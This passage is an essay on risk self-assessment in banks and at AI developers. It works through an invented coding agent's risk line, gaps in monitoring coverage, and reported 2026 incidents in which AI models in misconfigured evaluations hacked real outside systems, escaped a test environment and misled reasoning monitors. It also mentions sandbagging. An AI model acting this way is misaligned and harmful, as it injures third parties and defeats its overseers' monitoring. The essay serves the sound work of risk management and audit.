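The cash machines get the higher score, although the fire costs about 17 times as much per year on average. The order would be wrong even if the team had badly overestimated the chance of a fire, because one fire in a hundred years would still mean an average loss of €400,000 a year. Moving from 4 to 5 on the impact scale means a loss about ten times larger, but it raises the score by only a quarter. Both scores are within the bank's limit of 8, so it could accept both risks without further action.

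Risks with identical ratings can differ just as much. An event that costs €9 million every two years and one that costs €1.1 million every five years would both get a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, although the first costs about 20 times as much per year. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them would not solve the problem, because the cash machines and the fire would then tie at 6.

Averages of ratings cause similar problems. The Basel Committee counted "not applicable" as zero when it averaged the banks' answers. One question applied only to banks that outsource their independent reviews, and about half did not. Those that did rated themselves 3.85 out of 4 on average. Including the zeros would lower the average to about 1.9, making banks that considered themselves nearly perfect look seriously deficient.

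A bank can avoid most of this by recording the expected frequency and loss next to the points, as in the table. Those estimates will often be rough, but a colleague can dispute "once in twenty years" much more easily than a score of 1.

### Whether the other lines correct the errors

Defenders of RCSA don't claim that the first line's ratings are unbiased. They expect the other two lines to correct them. Arndorfer and Minto identify four weaknesses in this arrangement:

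- **The first line has the wrong incentives.** Banks have paid people mainly for revenue rather than control. At the Swiss bank UBS, the investment bank built up large positions in US mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and vaguely worded reports hid the true exposure from top management.
- **The second line lacks independence.** Risk staff may formally report to the board but deal with senior managers every day, and over time they can adopt the views of the people they are supposed to challenge.
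- **The second line lacks expertise.** The first line still pays better and attracts more experienced people. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorized positions for more than a year. Control staff made several inquiries, but did not press hard enough when Kerviel gave untruthful answers.
- **Internal audit may look in the wrong place.** Auditors plan their work around their own yearly assessment of risks, which depends on their experience and judgment.

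Arndorfer and Minto again use UBS as their example of the last weakness, although it doesn't fit very well. The bank's auditors examined the right trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but then took months to finish the report. Arndorfer and Minto propose adding outside auditors and supervisors as a fourth line. At Wells Fargo, however, the OCC's examiners also received the reports on sales violations, and the OCC has no record that they investigated the cause.

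These cases show that the three lines model can fail, but not how often it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and suggests this is partly because researchers can't randomly assign companies to adopt it and companies that do adopt it set it up in different ways. There is some evidence for internal audit by itself. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the managers of audited units may simply have felt safer after an audit, whether or not risk had fallen.

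*Whose Line Is It Anyway?* (2015), the consultancy Oliver Wyman's defense of the three lines of defense model, argues that institutions get poor results because they adopt the model half-heartedly. Some evidence supports this. *Blurred lines*, by Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor, draws on interviews with 19 people in the first and second lines of financial firms and finds that firms interpret the model differently and often blur the duties of each line. In Risk.net's *The three lines of defence*, a senior risk manager at a large US bank said the bank was about 80% of the way to a mature model, up from 30% three or four years earlier.

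This defense would be stronger if good implementation were more common. Eleven years after the Basel Committee issued its first principles, some of the world's most important banks still reported large gaps. A bank deciding whether to rely on the method should probably expect the results banks usually get rather than those of an ideal implementation.

Checking ratings against recorded losses is a better test of accuracy because it doesn't depend on anyone's candor about the ratings. But only one bank in the 2014 review mentioned using its loss data to judge the quality of its RCSAs, and only a few collected information on all events, including near misses. Losses can also come too late to serve as a warning. Executives at the Commonwealth Bank paid little attention to the risk function partly because the bank had not had large operational losses. Wells Fargo collected fees from unauthorized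 accounts for years before it was penalized. Complaints and dismissals, which the bank was already counting, would have given a much earlier warning.

The discussion may be worth having even if the ratings are wrong. The Australian institutions told APRA that their self-assessments were useful for bringing all the known problems together in one place. That helps the people who take part in the discussion more than it helps a board member who sees only the final score.

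Coppola, Fantini and colleagues (2026) defend RCSA in *How AI Can Transform Risk Self-Assessments in Banking*, a paper from the Boston Consulting Group, which advises banks on this work. They concede that many people consider RCSA a box-checking exercise and that the answers tend to be too positive, but they think the underlying framework is sound. They would have AI propose ratings from system logs, control tests and past incidents, and flag unusually optimistic entries before anyone finalizes them. They also want results expressed as expected losses instead of abstract scores. If this works, it will be largely because the ratings depend less on the business unit's opinion of itself.

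## A self-assessment at an AI developer and where it fails

Gomez and colleagues' plan for internal audit includes a sample risk register for an AI company, with five risks. The weights mentioned in the register's second entry are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

| Risk | Rating | Trend | Last assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
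| Outsiders use the model's hacking ability for a catastrophic cyberattack | 15 | Rising | Late 2025 |
| A state steals the model's weights | 15 | Steady | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Someone inside the company misuses an unreleased model | 8 | Steady | No date |
| Tests fail to detect a dangerous capability | 10 | Rising | No date |
| The model helps someone develop weapons of mass destruction | 15 | Rising | No date |

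This register is meant for planning audits and contains less than an RCSA would produce. It names no owners or controls, and a reader can't tell whether its ratings account for safeguards. That ambiguity matters even for planning, because Gomez and colleagues want auditors to concentrate on the highest residual risks. If the rating of 15 for stolen weights is inherent, better security would never lower it, and auditors would keep auditing a risk that the company might already have under control.

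A later step in their method supplies some of the missing information. They trace how each risk could lead to harm and mark where controls could stop it. For the cyberattack, these controls include tests for hacking ability, filters that block dangerous answers, monitoring after release and incident response. An RCSA would add ratings of how well the controls work.

### One line in full

Suppose an invented AI developer uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own, to maintain the software that trains its next model. The agent has write access to the training systems, which means it can change them. The team that runs those systems might fill in this line, using the invented bank's likelihood scale:

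| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Process | A coding agent maintains the training software |
| Risk event | The agent acts outside its instructions, for example by altering a training run that nobody asked it to touch |
| Causes | Ambiguous instructions; permissions broader than the task; a shortcut that helps the agent finish |
| Inherent risk | Likelihood 4 (several times a year) × impact 5 (severe harm inside or outside the company) = 20 |
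| Controls | Permission limits; monitoring of the agent's actions; human approval of changes |
| Control effectiveness | Design: adequate. Operation: adequate |
| Residual risk | Likelihood 2 (once every two to five years) × impact 5 = 10 |
| Risk appetite | Scores up to 8 |
| Decision | Reduce: keep clean copies of the training code and data, and check every run against them |
| Owner and review | Head of training systems; in three months, or when the agent changes |

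The residual score of 10 is above the limit of 8, so the owner can't simply accept the risk. None of the three controls would reduce the harm from the event, but with clean copies the team could find and undo an unwanted change. That might lower the impact to 4 and the score to 2 × 4 = 8, just within the limit.

Before the team finishes this work, someone outside the team tests the monitoring. The tester starts the agent in every way staff can, then looks for each run in the monitoring system. Runs that staff start from their own terminals never appear there. The team had missed this because it had checked the monitor only on runs the monitor had recorded.

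The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions in the runs it receives, but it receives only 60% of all runs, so it catches 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% overall. The likelihood returns to 3 (about once a year), and the residual risk rises to 3 × 5 = 15. Clean copies would no longer be enough, because lowering the impact to 4 would still leave a residual risk of 3 × 4 = 12. The company has to send every run through the monitor, or remove the agent's write access until it can.

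That mistake could happen in any industry and is straightforward to fix, but other difficulties have more to do with AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) lists four traits of AI risk that no other single field of risk management combines, and suggests a field to learn from for each: AI risk changes quickly (finance), usually involves an adversary (cybersecurity), takes many forms (enterprise risk management) and falls on society (environmental assessment). The list does not include the shortage of past losses, although this makes methods from finance in particular harder to transfer.

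### Severe events without a loss history

The AI developer has no record of past cases in which agents corrupted a model, and waiting to build one would mean letting the damage happen first. It may have to rely on expert estimates instead, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that researchers have done little work on how reliable such estimates are for frontier AI.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or how it would estimate the probabilities of its risks. The frameworks also concentrated on dangers the companies already understood. Anthropic's policy, for instance, recognized highly persuasive models as a potential risk but left them out of its commitments because the company did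 not yet understand the capability well enough. A risk register has the same weakness because it includes scores only for risks that someone has written down.

The best reply is that a company can estimate a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes one such method, which researchers have applied to nine models of cyber risk. They choose representative scenarios, divide each into a sequence of events, estimate every step and combine the results. For the coding agent, the calculation might look like this:

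| Step (invented numbers) | Team's estimate | After the independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year where a forbidden shortcut would help | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The agent takes the shortcut | 1% | 1% |
| Permission limits fail to stop it | 50% | 50% |
| Monitoring misses it | 10% | 46% |
| The human approver misses it | 50% | 50% |
| Incidents per year | 0.25 | 1.15 |

The company can test each of these steps without waiting for a disaster. It can give the agent the same tempting task hundreds of times in a simulation, whereas a bank can't repeatedly set fires in its data center to measure how often the sprinklers work. But low rates take many tests to confirm. Even if the agent took no shortcut in 300 trials, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, the figure in the table. The agent may also behave differently in a simulation than in real use.

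This method does not cover scenarios that nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues propose that companies estimate the risk from those too, even if the number is a guess. They point to the petroleum industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses try to turn unknown risks into documented ones. The more modest remedy in the EU's Code of Practice is for developers to leave a safety margin below their risk limit to allow for errors in the assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies' frameworks often lack such a margin.

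### Harm to people outside the company

A company that measures impact by its own losses will underrate harm to others. If the coding agent ruined a training run, the developer would lose weeks of expensive computing. If it broke into another company's database instead, the victim would suffer most of the harm, and the developer might rate the impact at only 2. The inherent score would then be 4 × 2 = 8, which is within the risk appetite even without any controls.

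The usual ways of setting a risk appetite can have the same bias. One standard technique is to estimate how much risk an organization can bear without endangering its own stability or long-term goals, but a large developer could survive many events that their victims could not.

According to AI Frontiers, environmental risk assessors consider several types of harm, such as damage to health, the economy and ecosystems. An AI developer could likewise give separate ratings for the impact on itself, its users, other organizations and the public, and use the highest. This would correct the impact scale, but the company's board would still decide how much harm to accept on behalf of people outside the company.

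In some industries a regulator makes that decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use thresholds for what a model can do, which make it hard to tell how likely anyone is to be harmed. Some also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, such as a competitor's model. If every developer accepts slightly more risk than the last one did, the total can keep rising even though each assessment shows only a small increase.

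Collman and colleagues think companies avoid stating total risk because an honest figure would discourage investors and might lead policymakers to stop them. They infer this partly from what the frameworks leave out, though companies could also have left it out through ignorance. But the incentive is real, and a limit set from outside would at least prevent a company from adjusting its risk appetite to fit its score.

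### Ratings that go out of date

The team's ratings apply to one version of the agent, with certain permissions and a certain level of monitoring. A new version may take shortcuts more often, and staff may connect it to tools the team never considered. If the next assessment is a year away, the register could be wrong for most of that time.

The AI Frontiers article recommends a practice from finance, where each type of risk has one owner and the owners meet regularly to discuss new threats. Finance is a good model for these meetings but a weaker one for rating risks. Market prices can move in seconds, but banks have long records of past movements, while a new AI model may do something that no earlier model could. The article also argues against using nuclear power as a model, because its technology changes slowly. Collman and colleagues nevertheless admire nuclear plants because their backup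 systems can often cope with several unprecedented failures. An AI developer could sensibly follow finance in how often it reviews risks and nuclear power in how much safety margin it builds in.

Companies can also tie reviews to changes instead of the calendar. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose examining slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger additional reviews, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse when one stopped being true. The coding agent's rating might lapse if the company installed a new model, widened the agent's permissions or monitored fewer than 95% of its runs.

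Gomez and colleagues recommend that AI companies at least update their audit plan during the year, for example every quarter. Updating the plan takes far fewer resources than carrying out more audits, because it mainly requires the chief audit executive's time. Deciding which changes should trigger a review is harder. If every small software update triggers one, the team may start approving old ratings without reading them, like the second employee in the bank example.

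### Controls that the AI system can affect

An AI agent can affect the controls on it in ways a fire can't, for instance by giving a misleading explanation to the person who approves its changes. It could also distort the inherent risk rating. Collman and colleagues warn that a highly capable model may deliberately do badly on a test, making the risk look lower than it is.

In 2026 a control failed during Anthropic's safety tests, and the models' reasoning made the consequences worse. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures the model's hacking ability by having it break into a simulated target to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The Claude models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).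 Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew about the connection.

As a result, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

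In an RCSA, the team would probably have rated the isolation of the test machines as adequate in both design and operation. The design was sound, since the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline as intended, but nobody had verified that they were offline. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the tests live, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

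The test records already contained evidence of the three incidents, the earliest from April, but Anthropic began its review only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic found all three by the next day. But the search missed a set of records, and in August the company discovered a fourth incident, from January, after assembling files for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as severe.

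Anthropic's first explanation was too favorable to its models. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that the internet was part of the simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward this belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous.

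The same reasoning could also have caused another control to fail. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the incidents, one type that reads a model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

The steps in the calculation for the invented coding agent may therefore not be independent. If every explanation that fools the monitor also fools the human approver, approval adds no protection in those cases, and the team's original estimate would double from 0.25 to 0.5 incidents a year.

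Developers can respond by treating the agent as a possible adversary. The AI Frontiers article recommends a cybersecurity method called FAIR, which assesses the attacker and the defenses separately. Testers could instruct an agent to get around the controls and see whether it succeeds. The company could also rely more on barriers that don't depend on trusting the agent, such as a missing network connection. These barriers also need testing, as Anthropic's case shows.

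Anthropic has since added tests for this behavior, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems.

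In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Isolation would not have helped, because the testers had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

### What outsiders could check

A company could miss a faulty control for months, so several proposals would bring in outsiders. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether a company follows its own framework. Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits with four levels of assurance. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the company.

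| Check | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | Ranges from policies and organization charts to interviews and technical systems | An outside firm, which may want to keep the company as a client | Fees and staff time; possibly too much for small developers |
| Frontier AI audit | Model tests and some internal information at level 1; detailed records and wider interviews at level 2; nearly everything above that | Lead auditors hold no stake in the company; payment does not depend on the result | Roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1; $1 million or more at level 2; several million a year above that |
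| Embedded assessment | Similar to an employee's, usually on site | Evaluators control their public reports, but the company can redact sensitive details | Substantial time from staff and from a small pool of evaluators |

A compliance review holds a developer only to what its framework promises. If the invented developer had promised to "monitor coding agents", it might pass with 60% coverage. If it had promised to monitor every run, a reviewer would need access to the logs, not just the policies, to find the breach. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a large accounting firm, which has experience with compliance, work with a firm that specializes in evaluating AI. They also warn that employees may withhold information because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a model's release.

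The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would also assess whether the company's practices are good enough. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks, and the auditors accept much of what the company tells them, so they would probably miss the monitoring gap. At level 2, auditors spend months comparing policy with practice and could find the gap if they sampled the right runs. The two highest levels were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

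Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors not independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own. The AI Frontiers article recommends using both internal and external auditors, partly because their skills often complement each other. Using both seems better for the coding agent, since an internal auditor could test the monitoring after every major change and an external auditor could check whether those tests were any good.

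Embedded evaluators would have the best chance of finding the gap. In a pilot in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. The employee found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that anyone would be much less likely to monitor it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's systems.

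Investigators who work on site may still lack full access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the escape that had prompted Anthropic's review. They could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Embedded evaluators may accidentally learn trade secrets, so the proposal includes supervised access and a waiting period before they can join a competitor.

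Close access also helps little if nobody acts on the findings, as when bank examiners received reports of Wells Fargo's sales violations but did not act on them. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose sending serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board and, in the longer term, to a government body if the board does not deal with them. But they suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. That might persuade more companies to take part, but a company could withdraw to keep the worst findings from the public.
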